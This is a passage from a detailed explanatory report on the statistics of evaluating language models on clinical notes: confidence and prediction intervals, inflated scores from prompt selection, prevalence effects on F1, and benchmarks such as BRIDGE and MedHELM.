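Only 34 of Oniani and colleagues' sentences are about advanced cancer. Training on 16 examples per category leaves 18 of them for testing. If a system found 15 of those 18, its recall would be 0.83, and finding one more or one fewer would change that by nearly six percentage points.

The usual error bar extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the proportion, where the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). Here it runs from 0.66 to 1.01, but a proportion can't exceed 1. If the system had found all 18, the interval would have zero width, which would wrongly imply that 18 sentences are enough to prove the system never misses a case.

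The Wilson interval avoids this by asking which true recalls could plausibly have produced the result:

centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z/(1 + z²/n) × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)

If a system finds 15 of 18 cancer sentences, the 95% Wilson interval for its recall runs from about 0.61 to 0.94. A system with a recall of 0.61 misses about two patients in five, while one with a recall of 0.94 misses about one in seventeen. That difference would matter greatly in a clinical service, but 18 sentences are too few to show which recall is closer to the truth. With 180 cancer sentences and the same recall, the interval would narrow to between 0.77 and 0.88.

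Researchers have debated how to calculate error bars for language models. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommended treating test questions as a random sample from a much larger population and reporting a standard error with every score. This would improve on most of the clinical literature. But the standard errors rely on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent results approximately follow a bell curve, so they can be unreliable when a test has few questions.

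Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated evaluations with 3 to 100 questions and found that the usual confidence intervals were too narrow. Even with 100 questions, the nominal 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. That shortfall is modest, but it was larger on smaller tests. The paper recommends Wilson intervals, or Bayesian intervals that initially treat every accuracy as equally likely. Bootstrapping, a popular alternative that repeatedly resamples the test data, also performed poorly, because resampling 18 sentences can't add variety that those sentences lack.

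F1 needs its own method for calculating an interval because it isn't an average over notes. Bowyer and colleagues start from the four counts (true and false positives, true and false negatives), simulate the underlying proportions that could have produced them, and calculate F1 for each simulation. System A from the first section found 80 of 100 patients and raised 40 false alarms in 1,000 notes. This method gives its F1 of 0.73 a 95% interval of roughly 0.65 to 0.79. The F1 formula leaves out the 860 notes that the system correctly ignored, so the score is based on only 140 notes.

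Even these intervals assume that the test cases are independent. Clinical sentences often aren't, since several can come from the same patient or from a copied-forward paragraph. A system that misreads one doctor's abbreviation may get all of that doctor's sentences wrong. Suppose the 18 cancer sentences came from six patients, three from each, and results within a patient had a correlation of 0.5. They would then carry about as much information as nine independent sentences. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of grouped questions, only a Bayesian model that accounted for the groups produced intervals with the right coverage at every sample size.

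### From ten datasets to an eleventh

A reader of a review has a different problem, because the scores come from many datasets and the reader's own hospital isn't one of them. Suppose that a few-shot method has a mean F1 of 69 on ten datasets, with a standard deviation of 15. The 95% confidence interval for the mean is

69 ± 2.26 × 15/√10, or about 58 to 80.

The confidence interval of 58 to 80 describes the average F1 over all datasets of this kind. It doesn't give the range a hospital should expect for its own F1. With 1,000 datasets, the interval would shrink to about 68 to 70, but scores on individual datasets would vary as much as before.

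What the hospital needs is a prediction interval, which estimates where the result for one new dataset will fall. Higgins and colleagues proposed one for medical research in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* (2009). *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies* applies the same formula to the performance of a prediction model in a new population:

mean ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

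Here τ is the standard deviation of true performance between settings, SE is the standard error of the mean, and t comes from a t-distribution with k − 2 degrees of freedom for k studies. With ten datasets, t is 2.31. If the whole standard deviation of 15 reflects real differences, the interval is 69 ± 36, or 33 to 105. F1 can't exceed 100, so in practice the interval is about 33 to 100.

Such a wide interval is nearly useless for planning, and it accurately reflects how little we can infer from the ten scores about an eleventh dataset. Ge and colleagues' phrase "only speculative estimates" seems about right for it.

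The calculation has weaknesses that bias it in different directions. Some of the spread of 15 comes from small test sets, so the true τ is lower. If each score had a sampling error of 5 points, τ would be about 14, which makes little difference. The formula also assumes that true performance follows a bell curve, which can't be quite right because it gives an upper limit above 100.

The more serious assumption is that the new setting resembles the old ones. Higgins and colleagues require the new study to be "sufficiently similar" to those already in the analysis. They formalise this as exchangeability, which means that nobody would have a reason, before seeing the results, to expect any particular setting to do better or worse. A hospital's discharge summaries are hardly exchangeable with posts from Weibo or with sentences that researchers selected because they mention one of four diseases.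 The range of 33 to 100 could therefore be too narrow or centred in the wrong place. More published datasets would help only if their text were more like hospital text.

### Picking the best prompt

The errors discussed so far are as likely to lower a score as to raise it. Choosing between prompts by their scores, however, tends to overstate performance, because the highest score usually reflects good luck as well as a good prompt.

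Suppose that a team writes 20 prompts and tries them all on 50 labelled notes. Unknown to the team, every prompt has a true accuracy of exactly 70%. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/50), or 6.5 points. The largest of 20 independent draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best prompt will score about

70 + 1.87 × 6.5 = 82%.

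Reporting the best of several prompts tested on a small set of notes tends to overstate accuracy. Suppose a team tests 20 prompts on the same 50 notes, each prompt has a true accuracy of 70%, and the prompts make errors independently. The best prompt will score about 82% by chance, and the team reports that score. On new notes the same prompt will average 70%, and people may blame the new notes for the drop. With 500 notes instead of 50, the best prompt would score about 74%.

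This calculation exaggerates the problem because it treats the prompts' errors as independent. Similar prompts tend to fail on the same notes, and if the test happens to be easy, all 20 scores rise together. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, the best-scoring prompt would score about 79%. Real prompts also differ in quality, so choosing the one with the best score usually brings some improvement as well as luck.

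In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had language models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions, kept each rewrite that scored better on a small selection set, and checked the results on 600 separate items. When the selection set had 16 items, the final scores on it were 13 to 20 points higher than the accuracy on the separate items. With 256 items, the difference was 1 to 5 points.

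The models were mostly small and the tasks included sorting questions and solving arithmetic problems, so the exact figures may not carry over to clinical text. But the mechanism depends on measurement noise, and hospital datasets are often as small as the ones tested. Two automatic prompt optimisers, GEPA and MIPROv2, also overstated their improvements, by 26 and 7 points respectively, with 16 validation items.

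The remedy for an inflated score is to test the chosen prompt on notes that were not used to choose it. Hu and Tang found that 64 such items removed the average bias in the reported improvement, though a single estimate was still off by about 6 points.

Selection can happen without software. An informatician who rewords a prompt all afternoon and keeps the best version is selecting by hand. So are researchers who try several sets of label words and report the best result as their main one, as Jiao and colleagues did with six.

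### What counts as few-shot

The notes used to choose a prompt also need labels, and Perez, Kiela and Cho argued in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021) that most of the field had not counted them. A paper might put five examples in the prompt but use hundreds of others to choose the wording, which Perez and colleagues called tuned few-shot learning. In true few-shot learning, the five examples are the only labelled data, so every decision has to rely on them.

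A team with only five labeled examples can choose a prompt by cross-validation. For each prompt, they give the model four of the examples, check how well it predicts the label of the fifth, and repeat this until each example has been left out once. They then choose the prompt with the best average. A second method adds the examples one at a time and checks how well the model predicts each label from the examples before it.

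Perez and colleagues tested both methods of choosing a prompt on 41 kinds of factual question, such as where a person was born, using nine language models and about 12 prompts per question. The chosen prompts were 5 to 7 percentage points less accurate than the best ones. On average, they beat a randomly chosen prompt, but they closed only 20 to 40% of the gap between the average prompt and the best.

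The choice of prompt was also unreliable, with roughly a 27% chance of lowering accuracy by about 13% compared with the average prompt. Using up to 40 examples brought no consistent improvement. This is rather discouraging, because 40 labelled notes are already a lot for a doctor to produce.

Some of the 5-to-7-point gap may be a winner's curse, because Perez and colleagues seem to have picked the best prompt by its test accuracy and then reported that same accuracy, which would overstate how well the prompt works. Their models are also long out of date and were tested on recalling facts, which is unlike reading clinical notes, so the gap is now of historical interest.

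Whatever the model, though, they recommend that researchers count every example they used for any decision, including the choice of prompt. If a hospital puts five examples in a prompt and uses 200 labelled notes to choose the wording, it has a 205-label system. A fair comparison would be with whatever else the hospital could do with 205 labels, which might include fine-tuning. The system may still be reported as "5-shot", and a second hospital that has only five labels should expect a worse result.

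### The same system at a different prevalence

A balanced test raised System A's F1 from 73% to 87%, and the gap is much wider for rarer conditions. Take a system with a sensitivity (recall) of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.90, meaning that it correctly ignores 90% of notes without advanced cancer. In 1,000 notes:

| Prevalence | True cases flagged | True cases missed | False alarms | Precision | F1 |
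|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 425 | 75 | 50 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| 10% | 85 | 15 | 90 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| 2% | 17 | 3 | 98 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

A model that looks excellent on a balanced test can produce about six false alarms in every seven flags when the prevalence is 2%.

A balanced test also makes a high F1 easier to get. A system that flags every note has an F1 of 2 × prevalence/(1 + prevalence), which is 0.67 on a balanced test and 0.04 at 2% prevalence. An F1 in the high 60s is therefore little better than flagging every note on a balanced test, but it can be a good result when positive notes are rare.

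The table holds sensitivity and specificity fixed, which is a simplification. In the simulations in *Area under the ROC Curve has the most consistent evaluation*, sensitivity fell and specificity rose as prevalence decreased. The cases may also differ between hospital settings. Patients in a specialist unit often have advanced, heavily documented disease, while elsewhere a patient's notes may mention the disease in only one ambiguous sentence. A hospital can use the formula to correct a published F1 for prevalence, but this is accurate only if its positive notes are as easy to recognise as the paper's.

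Experts disagree about whether to use F1 for rare conditions. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, strongly recommends F1 over accuracy when fewer than 40% of patients have the disease. It suggests that reporting accuracy for rare conditions may partly explain why performance often drops in practice. In *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently*, Assel and Vickers (2025) reject F1 as a measure of clinical usefulness.

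Assel and Vickers consider several hypothetical tests for deciding who should have a cancer biopsy, when 20% of patients have cancer. One has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90%, and another has 99% and 47%. Doctors who would accept ten biopsies to find one cancer should prefer the second, because it finds many more cancers at an acceptable cost. F1 prefers the first, by 60% to 48%. They recommend net benefit instead:

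net benefit = true positives/N − (false positives/N) × pt/(1 − pt)

Here N is the number of patients and pt is the lowest probability of disease at which a doctor would act. If pt is 10%, a false alarm counts one-ninth as much as a correctly identified patient.

Systems A and B in the first section had the same F1 of 0.73, but net benefit can distinguish them. System A finds 16 more patients than System B and raises 28 more false alarms, so staff read 44 extra notes, or 2.75 for each extra patient. At a threshold of 10%, System A has a net benefit of 0.076 and System B has 0.063. System B would be better only if the palliative care team thought that reading 2.75 notes was too much work to find one more patient, which seems unlikely when a note takes two minutes to read.

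F1 is a better guide than accuracy when a condition is rare, but it is a poor basis for comparing studies with different prevalences or for choosing a system. Publishing the counts of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives would let each hospital calculate the metrics it needs.

Prompt selection and a change in prevalence can together make a test score a poor guide to performance in use. Suppose the winning prompt from earlier, with its reported accuracy of 82%, was tested on 25 positive and 25 negative notes, and its true sensitivity and specificity are both 70%. At a hospital where 10% of notes mention advanced cancer, its F1 will be 0.32, even though the reported accuracy was calculated correctly and the hospital's notes are no harder to read than the test notes.

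### Scores that are too low

Choosing the best performer on the test data inflates its score, and so does testing on data with a higher share of positive cases than the hospital's own. Chance in the examples, order, seed and test notes adds variation without inflating scores on average, but it will make some good systems look bad. With the invented figures from the start of this section, the examples, order and seed together produce a standard deviation of 6.7 points, so about one draw in six would score at least that far below the method's average.

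Schoch and Ji (2025) found in *Monte Carlo Sampling for Analyzing In-Context Examples* that whether one example beats none depends heavily on which example it is. If a team adds one example and the score falls, it may have picked a bad example rather than shown that examples don't help. Researchers who compare many methods also tend to use untuned prompts, so a hospital that tunes its prompt could get better results.

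A few-shot score can fall even when extra examples improve the system, because removing those examples from the test pool changes its mix of categories. In Oniani and colleagues' dataset, drawing equal numbers from each category removes a larger share of the rarest one. Cancer sentences make up 7.0% of the test set in the 4-shot setting (30 of 428) but only 4.7% in the 16-shot setting (18 of 380). For a system with a fixed sensitivity of 0.85 and specificity of 0.90 for cancer, this change alone would cut the F1 for that category from 0.54 to 0.44.

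Errors in the reference labels usually lower scores as well. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 notes mention advanced cancer, and the doctors labelling them overlook ten of these and wrongly mark ten others. A system that was right about every note would have an F1 of 0.90. Even Gehrmann and colleagues' clinicians sometimes disagreed, so some of a system's apparent mistakes may be correct answers. However, if a system learns the doctors' mistakes from its examples, the same labels will inflate its score. A hospital can check for both problems cheaply by having a second doctor reread the notes on which the system and the labels disagree, along with a sample of those on which they agree.

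## Benchmarks built from real clinical records

A hospital that can't test every model on its own notes can look at how models performed on notes from elsewhere. *BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025), one of the largest tests of language models on clinical text, evaluated 95 models on 87 tasks drawn from 59 existing datasets in nine languages. It appeared as a preprint in April 2025 and in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in 2026.

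Of the 87 tasks in BRIDGE, 68 use health records or clinical case reports, and 19 use online consultations between patients and doctors. The benchmark includes MIMIC and other collections of de-identified notes, which have abbreviations and untidy writing that exam questions lack. But not all of the text is from hospital records, since doctors write case reports for publication and the three Norwegian tasks come from NorSynthClinical, a synthetic corpus.

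Each model did each task in three ways: from an instruction alone (zero-shot), with five worked examples (five-shot), and with a request to reason step by step. The best zero-shot score was 44.8 out of 100, from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The best five-shot score was 55.5, from the older Gemini 1.5 Pro. Five examples improved 91 of the 95 models, even though the researchers picked the examples at random. Asking for step-by-step reasoning slightly improved only 11 models.

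### What a score of 44.8 means

The overall score is the average of 87 task scores, and the tasks use different metrics. The best zero-shot results by type of task show how far apart they are:

| Type of task | Main metric | Best zero-shot score |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether one statement follows from another | Accuracy | 87.6 |
| Sorting text into categories | Accuracy | 70.9 |
| Named entity recognition | F1 | 49.4 |
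| Rating how similar two texts are | Accuracy | 48.5 |
| Summarising | Word overlap | 34.7 |
| Extracting events with their details | F1 | 31.8 |
| Answering questions in free text | Word overlap | 18.4 |
| Assigning medical codes | Accuracy or F1 | 9.9 |

ROUGE compares a model's text with a reference text by counting shared words, shared pairs of words and the longest shared sequence, so a score of 20 doesn't mean that 20% of the answers were right. Wu and colleagues describe it as measuring the share of the reference that the answer reproduces. By that definition, if the reference is "Refer to palliative care for advanced pancreatic cancer" (an invented example), the answer "Palliative consult requested, metastatic pancreatic ca" scores 17 out of 100, while "Do not refer to palliative care for advanced pancreatic cancer" scores 100 even though it gives the opposite advice.

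One problem with accuracy is that models can earn points by guessing. A model that guesses at random scores about 50% on a balanced yes-or-no task, but almost 0% when it has to choose among hundreds of diagnosis codes.

So 44.8 can't naturally be read as a share of anything. Because no task has a pass mark, nobody can count how many tasks a model handled. Medical Economics' *Medical AI scores high on exams but stumbles on real patient care* (2026) wrongly took the score to mean that the strongest model handled fewer than half of the clinical tasks.

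The usual comparison with exams also combines scores from two different models. According to Mass General Brigham's *New Benchmark Evaluates AI for Everyday Patient Care*, the highest-performing model scored as high as 92 on exams and only 44.8 on BRIDGE. In the preprint, the model that scored 92 is DeepSeek-R1, and its BRIDGE score is 44.2. The error makes little difference, but the comparison would be weak even without it, because the 92 is plain accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

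Averages by language have the same problem because each language has different tasks. One pair of tasks allows a fair comparison, because the Russian version is a full translation of the English one. Every model did better in English. On the leaderboard, GPT-4o scored 87.4 in English and 84.7 in Russian. The gap is small, and some of it could come from the translation. It is weak evidence about languages with less text online than Russian.

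### Newer models

The models in the preprint are now old, but its public leaderboard, Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital's *BRIDGE (Benchmarking Large Language Models for Understanding Real-world Clinical Practice Text)* (2025), had grown to 107 models by April 2026. Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, ranked first with no examples in the prompt, scoring 46.7. It is small enough for a hospital to run on its own hardware, and it beat DeepSeek-R1, which is about twenty times its size.

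With five examples, Gemma 4 31B scored 54.9, second to Gemini 1.5 Pro. The highest-ranked commercial models on the leaderboard date from 2024 and 2025, so the results don't show how the best current commercial models would score.

Most of the 0.63-point gap between first and second place comes from a single task, removing personal details from Spanish clinical text, which accounts for 0.55 points. Gemma 4 31B scored 47 on this task with five examples, while the smaller Gemma 4 26B scored 94. The larger model's low score is therefore more likely due to the format of its answers than to an inability to find names in Spanish text.

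### What the five examples add

Five examples raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's overall score by 11.7 points and Gemma 4 31B's by 8.1. Averaging the leaderboard's scores by kind of task shows where this came from:

| Kind of task | Number of tasks | Average gain, Gemini 1.5 Pro | Average gain, Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing from fixed labels | 35 | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| Extracting items from text | 42 | 20.9 | 15.4 |
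| Writing free text | 10 | 4.0 | 3.2 |

The extraction tasks account for 87% of Gemini's gain and 91% of Gemma's. If the extraction tasks had improved only as much as the label tasks, Gemini's overall gain would have been about 3 points instead of 11.7.

The palliative care team sorts notes into "advanced cancer" and everything else. This is a classification task, and the main reported gain from few-shot prompting comes mostly from a different kind of task. Based on BRIDGE's results, the team can expect five examples to add one to three points to a strong model's score, unless its definition of "advanced cancer" is unusual.

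Extraction tasks gain so much partly because of their output format. A model has to list each item in a set form, such as the entity followed by its type and status. When a model broke the format on a label task, Wu and colleagues replaced its answer with a random label, which still earns some points. On an extraction task, they treated the answer as empty, which earns none.

Weak models often seem to have failed in this way. Without examples, Llama3-OpenBioLLM-8B, a small medical model, scored no more than about 5 on any of the 42 extraction tasks, and 0 on many. Five example notes per task raised its overall score from 14.2 to 33.1, too large a gain to have come from learned medicine alone.

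Format problems can lower a strong model's score too. On MTS, a labeling task, five examples raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score from 6 to 37 but Gemma 4 31B's only from 38 to 39. The examples apparently fixed a problem that only Gemini had.

The other reason is the labelling convention, the original annotators' rules for what to mark and what to call it. In the Spanish task, the ten top-ranked zero-shot models all scored between 27 and 39. With five examples, eight of the ten scored between 88 and 96. It is more likely that the models were all breaking the same rule until the examples made it clear than that models of very different sizes, from different companies, were all equally bad at recognising names and dates and then became good at it after five notes.

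The few-shot gain is still useful, because hospitals have their own conventions and a model that can learn them from five notes is valuable. But a low zero-shot score on extraction is poor evidence that a model can't read clinical text, since the model may just not know the expected format or annotation conventions. BRIDGE wasn't designed to separate the effects of format, convention and real learning. That would take an experiment in which some models get the full annotation rules and no examples.

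Each task also had only one random set of five examples. The 95% interval around Gemini's score of 55.5 runs from 54.7 to 56.3, but it comes from resampling the results, so it doesn't include the variation from drawing different examples. That variation should mostly average out over 87 tasks, but not on a single task, which is usually what a hospital cares about. BRIDGE also used only one instruction per task. Because models are sensitive to wording, the eCream Project's *ECREAM-LLM Leaderboard*, which covers emergency and acute care in six languages, scores every task with several prompts.

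### Six small models at a Swiss hospital

Many hospitals don't want to send notes to an outside company, so they are interested in models small enough to run in-house. Xu, Pythoud, Thorball and colleagues (2025), in *"Small" Large Language Models in the hospital*, tested six such models on de-identified French records from a Swiss hospital. The final version, published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* in 2026, covers models with 8 to 24 billion weights, all tested zero-shot.

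*Small LLMs Fail Complex Hospital Tasks in Real-World Trial* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the results for six LLMs. The tests used stored records, so this wasn't a trial in the medical sense. On simple retrieval (finding a stated fact in a long text), Llama 3.1 had an F1 of 99.8% and Mistral Small 99.7%. On finding personal details to remove, the best of the six reached a macro-F1 of 0.33 to 0.34, while a conventional model fine-tuned for the job reached 0.94. The best score for extracting the side effects of immune therapy from discharge notes was 0.35.

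The models also did poorly on the writing tasks. Clinicians found invented content in 55% of one model's translations and rated the patient summaries and decision support between dissatisfied and neutral.

The 0.33 in the Swiss study may be low because the models had no examples, not because small models can't de-identify notes. On BRIDGE's Spanish de-identification task, the score without examples was almost the same, but with five examples Gemma 4 26B reached 94 and Qwen2.5-32B reached 92. Both are only slightly larger than the largest model in the Swiss study. The comparison is loose because the language, the notes and the averaging all differ, and much smaller models did poorly on the Spanish task even with examples. But the Swiss study compared a model that had seen labelled notes with six that had seen none. The obvious next test is to give those six some examples, which would take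 someone at the hospital an hour.

Even an F1 of 0.94 may not be enough for removing personal details from clinical records. If recall is also about 94%, roughly one personal detail in seventeen stays in the text.

### Specialised models against general ones

The fine-tuned Swiss model is one example of a specialised tool beating general ones. Another comes from *GLiNER-BioMed* (Yazdani, Stepanov and Teodoro, 2026), which presents a family of small models that only do named entity recognition. The user types category names, such as "drug" or "disease", and the model compares each name with every stretch of up to 12 words in the text.

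The larger versions of GLiNER-BioMed have around half a billion weights. Given no examples, the best one scored a micro-F1 of 59.8% across eight datasets. OpenBioLLM-70B, a medical language model more than a hundred times larger, scored 36.3%, even though it was used to help label GLiNER-BioMed's training data.

Yazdani and colleagues found out why the big model did so badly. They gave it the exact words to classify, so that it only had to name the category, and its F1 rose from 36.3% to 78.6%. Its main trouble was deciding where an entity starts and stops, which is partly a matter of convention. (Is the entity "cancer", "pancreatic cancer" or "metastatic pancreatic cancer"?)

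A second version of GLiNER-BioMed, which processes the text and the category names separately, performed best with few examples. Its score rose from 54.9% with no examples to 70.4% in the 10-shot setting. That 15.5-point gain is close to Gemma 4 31B's on BRIDGE's extraction tasks.

A hospital shouldn't plan on getting 70%, though, for several reasons:

- A "shot" here is a whole passage. The eight datasets average about eight marked entities per passage, so ten ordinary passages would contain about 80 labels.
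- These weren't ordinary passages. Yazdani and colleagues chose them to cover every category and then to contain as many different categories as possible. Somebody has to label a lot of text before anyone can choose that way.
- The scoring was lenient. A prediction counted as correct if the category was right and the words overlapped with the reference, so marking "cancer" in "metastatic pancreatic cancer" got full credit.
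- Most of the text wasn't hospital notes. It included research abstracts, drug labels and posts by patients.

On BRIDGE, most language models specialised for medicine scored below comparable general models. Llama-3-70B-UltraMedical, for instance, scored 33.4 without examples, while the general Llama 3.1 of the same size scored 39.1. Wu and colleagues blame outdated base models and training text from journals instead of health records. MedGemma 27B was an exception, scoring 40.8 against 39.9 for its general counterpart, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

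The advantage of fine-tuned models may also be shrinking for judging whole notes. In 2026, Zhu and colleagues reported that leading models such as GPT-5, given no examples, decisively outperformed fine-tuned BERT models at making predictions from clinical notes. A small specialised model is still sensible to try first for marking exact words in a text. It is also cheap to run and can stay inside the hospital.

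### Errors in the reference labels

Some of the model errors that BRIDGE counts may actually be errors in its labels. Wu and colleagues used the labels that came with each dataset without having clinicians check them, which they list as a limitation. Some labels came from expert annotators and others from structured fields in the record. If a label comes from a billing field that lists no cancer, but the discharge summary describes liver metastases, a model that reads the summary correctly will be marked wrong.

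Label errors probably explain a small part of the gap between the best zero-shot text classification score, 70.9, and 100. To explain the whole gap, about 29% of the labels would have to be wrong, which seems far too many for datasets that researchers have used for years.

Label errors matter much more near the top of the scale. On CARES-Area, a task with Spanish radiology reports, the seven best five-shot models all scored between 94 and 96. Because their scores are so close, the last five points may well reflect wrong or debatable labels, though they could also reflect reports that are too hard for every model. Ranking models by their scores on such a task mostly measures noise.

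When a model's label differs from the dataset's in an extraction task, both are often defensible. CADEC, one of the GLiNER-BioMed datasets, consists of patients' reports about their medicines. OpenBioLLM-70B had an F1 of 32.6% on CADEC even when it was told which words to classify. In 86% of its errors, it labeled an adverse drug event as a symptom. A headache caused by a drug is a symptom, but the dataset's rules require the label "adverse drug event". A drug-safety team would need that distinction, but most other users wouldn't care about it.

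Nobody has published a count of the label errors across BRIDGE. It would take clinicians who speak nine languages.

### MedHELM and the choice of a model

*Nature Medicine* published a second large benchmark in March 2026. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026) starts from what health workers do all day. The team drew up a list of 98 tasks, asked 29 clinicians to review it, and expanded it to 121 in response to their comments. The benchmark itself has 37 tests, 14 of them on private data that model developers can't have trained on. Nine models took all 37:

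| Category | Range of the nine models' average scores |
|---|---|
| Patient communication and education | 0.76–0.89 |
| Writing clinical notes | 0.74–0.85 |
| Clinical decision support | 0.63–0.77 |
| Medical research assistance | 0.65–0.75 |
| Administration and workflow | 0.53–0.63 |

MedHELM's ranking of task types is almost the reverse of BRIDGE's, with writing at the top instead of near the bottom. This is mostly because the two benchmarks score free text differently. MedHELM uses a jury of three language models to rate each answer for accuracy, completeness and clarity, while BRIDGE counts words shared with a reference answer. GPT-4o averages 74 out of 100 on MedHELM and 44 on BRIDGE, but the higher score doesn't mean it is more ready for use on a ward.

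Clinicians also rated 56 of the answers that the jury scored. The jury's agreement with them was 0.47, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the clinicians' average agreement with each other was 0.43. The jury therefore did about as well as another clinician would, but the clinicians didn't agree much, and the 56 answers came from only two of the 13 free-text tests.

MedHELM also screened the reference answers in five of its tests. In three, fewer than 5% looked faulty. In the other two, the jury gave similar average scores whether or not the reference was faulty, which the paper presents as robustness. It could also mean that the jury makes little use of the reference, which is worrying only if the jury can't identify the right answer without it.

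Models are bad at assigning billing codes on both benchmarks, but the two rank models differently. Gemini 1.5 Pro has the best five-shot score on BRIDGE, yet it came last of the nine models on MedHELM, winning 23% of its head-to-head comparisons. The two teams tested different releases, and without the examples it ranked seventh on the BRIDGE leaderboard. A hospital that wants a model to extract items with a few examples should give more weight to BRIDGE, while one that wants help with letters to patients should look at MedHELM.

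Rankings sometimes carry over from one kind of test to another, even from exams. A 2026 comparison of general models with specialised clinical tools, also in *Nature Medicine*, found that exam scores and clinicians' ratings of answers to real questions favoured the same models. This fits the moderate correlation Kim and Yoon found between exam and clinical scores. Answering a doctor's question is a lot like answering an exam question, so a model that is good at one should be good at the other. Extracting facts from notes is less like either, and exam scores were nearly useless for predicting how well models did it.

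### The live record, the user and the consequence

A test that uses real clinical text can still be unrealistic in other ways. For tasks that draw on full health records, Wu and colleagues selected the relevant fields and put them into a template, with headings such as "Chief Complaint" and "Examination". On a ward, somebody has to build software that finds those fields in a record where the scan result may be missing and the discharge summary hasn't been written yet. The quality of a model's answers is limited by the text it receives, and benchmarks don't test the step that produces that text.

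Benchmarks built from real clinical records treat each note as a separate case. Luo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A clinical environment simulator for dynamic AI evaluation*, object that fixed datasets miss the cascading effects of care decisions. Suppose a system misses a patient with advanced cancer in March. Nobody calls the palliative care team, so the notes from the next admission don't mention palliative care, which makes the patient harder to find in June. A benchmark that happened to contain both notes would count two independent errors.

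Nobody acts on a model's answers in a benchmark, so the results can't show whether staff would catch its mistakes. It would help if the model flagged uncertain answers, but MedHELM doesn't systematically test whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

Finally, the scores give equal weight to errors with very different consequences. In de-identification, missing a patient's surname can breach the patient's privacy, while deleting a drug name by mistake makes a sentence harder to read, but each counts as one error.

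## Experiments that change the examples, the wording or the model

BRIDGE gave every model one instruction and one random set of five examples for each task. A hospital will write its own instruction, label its own examples and probably change models within a year or two, so it needs to know how much its results depend on those choices. Researchers can measure this by changing one choice, keeping the task and the notes the same, and checking how much the output changes. Using the same notes ensures that neither version does better just because its notes were easier.

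It helps to compare the outputs as well as the scores. Two prompts could each flag 100 of 1,000 notes for advanced cancer and have the same F1, even if only 70 notes are on both lists.

Researchers often report agreement of this kind as Cohen's kappa, which they calculate as follows:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The two prompts agree on 940 notes (70 that both flag and 870 that neither does), so the observed agreement is 0.94. If each had flagged a random tenth of the notes, their expected agreement would be 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.82. Kappa is therefore 0.12/0.18, or 0.67. Even with a kappa this high, three in ten of the patients on one list would drop off if the hospital used the other prompt.

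### Fifteen models and six ways of prompting

Spaanderman, Prathaban and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*, tested 15 models that hospitals can download and run themselves. The models filled in fields such as tumour size and type from 4,060 pathology and radiology reports, written in Dutch, English or Czech. Each model worked in six ways:

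- with no examples
- with one example
- with three examples, which the paper calls few-shot
- with examples that reason step by step
- with a vote over several such answers
- with a "prompt graph", which splits the task into a series of smaller questions

Few-shot prompting improved on zero-shot prompting by an average of 5.1% (95% interval 2.4% to 7.8%), but this average seems to cover only the 28 of the 105 combinations of model and dataset in which few-shot prompting ranked first. A hospital that adds three examples without checking that they help should probably expect a smaller improvement. The abstract gives a 13% improvement for prompt graphs and few-shot prompting together, but in the results only prompt graphs come near that, at 12.7%. Prompt graphs also took 37.6 seconds per report, compared with 4.5 for few-shot prompting.

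Spaanderman and colleagues then estimated how much of the variance in scores came from the choice of model and how much from the prompting strategy:

| Reports | Prompting strategy (%) | Model (%) | Left over (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch, neurodegenerative diseases | 35.0 | 18.6 | 46.5 |
| Dutch, liver tumours | 30.8 | 23.9 | 45.4 |
| Dutch, soft-tissue tumours | 1.9 | 28.4 | 69.7 |
| Dutch, melanomas | 1.7 | 17.9 | 80.5 |
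| English, soft-tissue tumours | 0.7 | 20.8 | 78.6 |
| Dutch, bowel cancer spread to the liver | 0.4 | 36.7 | 62.9 |
| Czech, sarcomas | 0.2 | 21.5 | 78.3 |

The model explained 18% to 37% of the variance and the prompting strategy 0.2% to 35%, which left 45% to 80% unexplained. The prompting strategy explained less than 2% on five of the seven datasets and about a third on the other two. The model's share would probably be smaller among models a hospital would consider, because three of the 15 were tiny, with at most 4 billion weights. These three averaged 0.57 out of 1, while the small, medium and large general models averaged 0.77 to 0.78.

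Some of the remainder is probably interaction between model and strategy. If three examples help eight models and hurt seven by about the same amount, the average effect of adding examples is close to zero, even though the examples affect all 15. This analysis would then count almost all of that effect in the remainder rather than under prompting strategy. So a share of 0.2% doesn't show that a hospital can ignore how it prompts its model.

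The remaining variation is probably partly due to chance. Spaanderman and colleagues picked the examples at random and ran most models at a temperature of 0.6, which makes their word choice partly random. They report one score for each combination of model, strategy and dataset, so readers can't separate the interaction from chance. Repeating the few-shot runs with different examples would make that possible. At 4.5 seconds per report, one model could process all 1,252 melanoma reports with ten different sets of examples in about 16 hours.

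Each dataset was analyzed separately, so differences between diseases can't explain any of the remaining variation. Spaanderman and colleagues conclude that the task mattered more than model size or prompting strategy. Their evidence is that the best score on each dataset ranged from 0.70 to 0.95. This comparison is rough, since the datasets have different fields, which are scored with different metrics.

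One of those metrics, a software rating of how similar the model's free-text answers were to the reference, can also hide large changes in output. It gave "No evidence of tumour" and "Evidence of tumour" a similarity of 0.96 out of 1. Spaanderman and colleagues point this out themselves and recommend fixed categories wherever negation matters.

### Three prompts and two models

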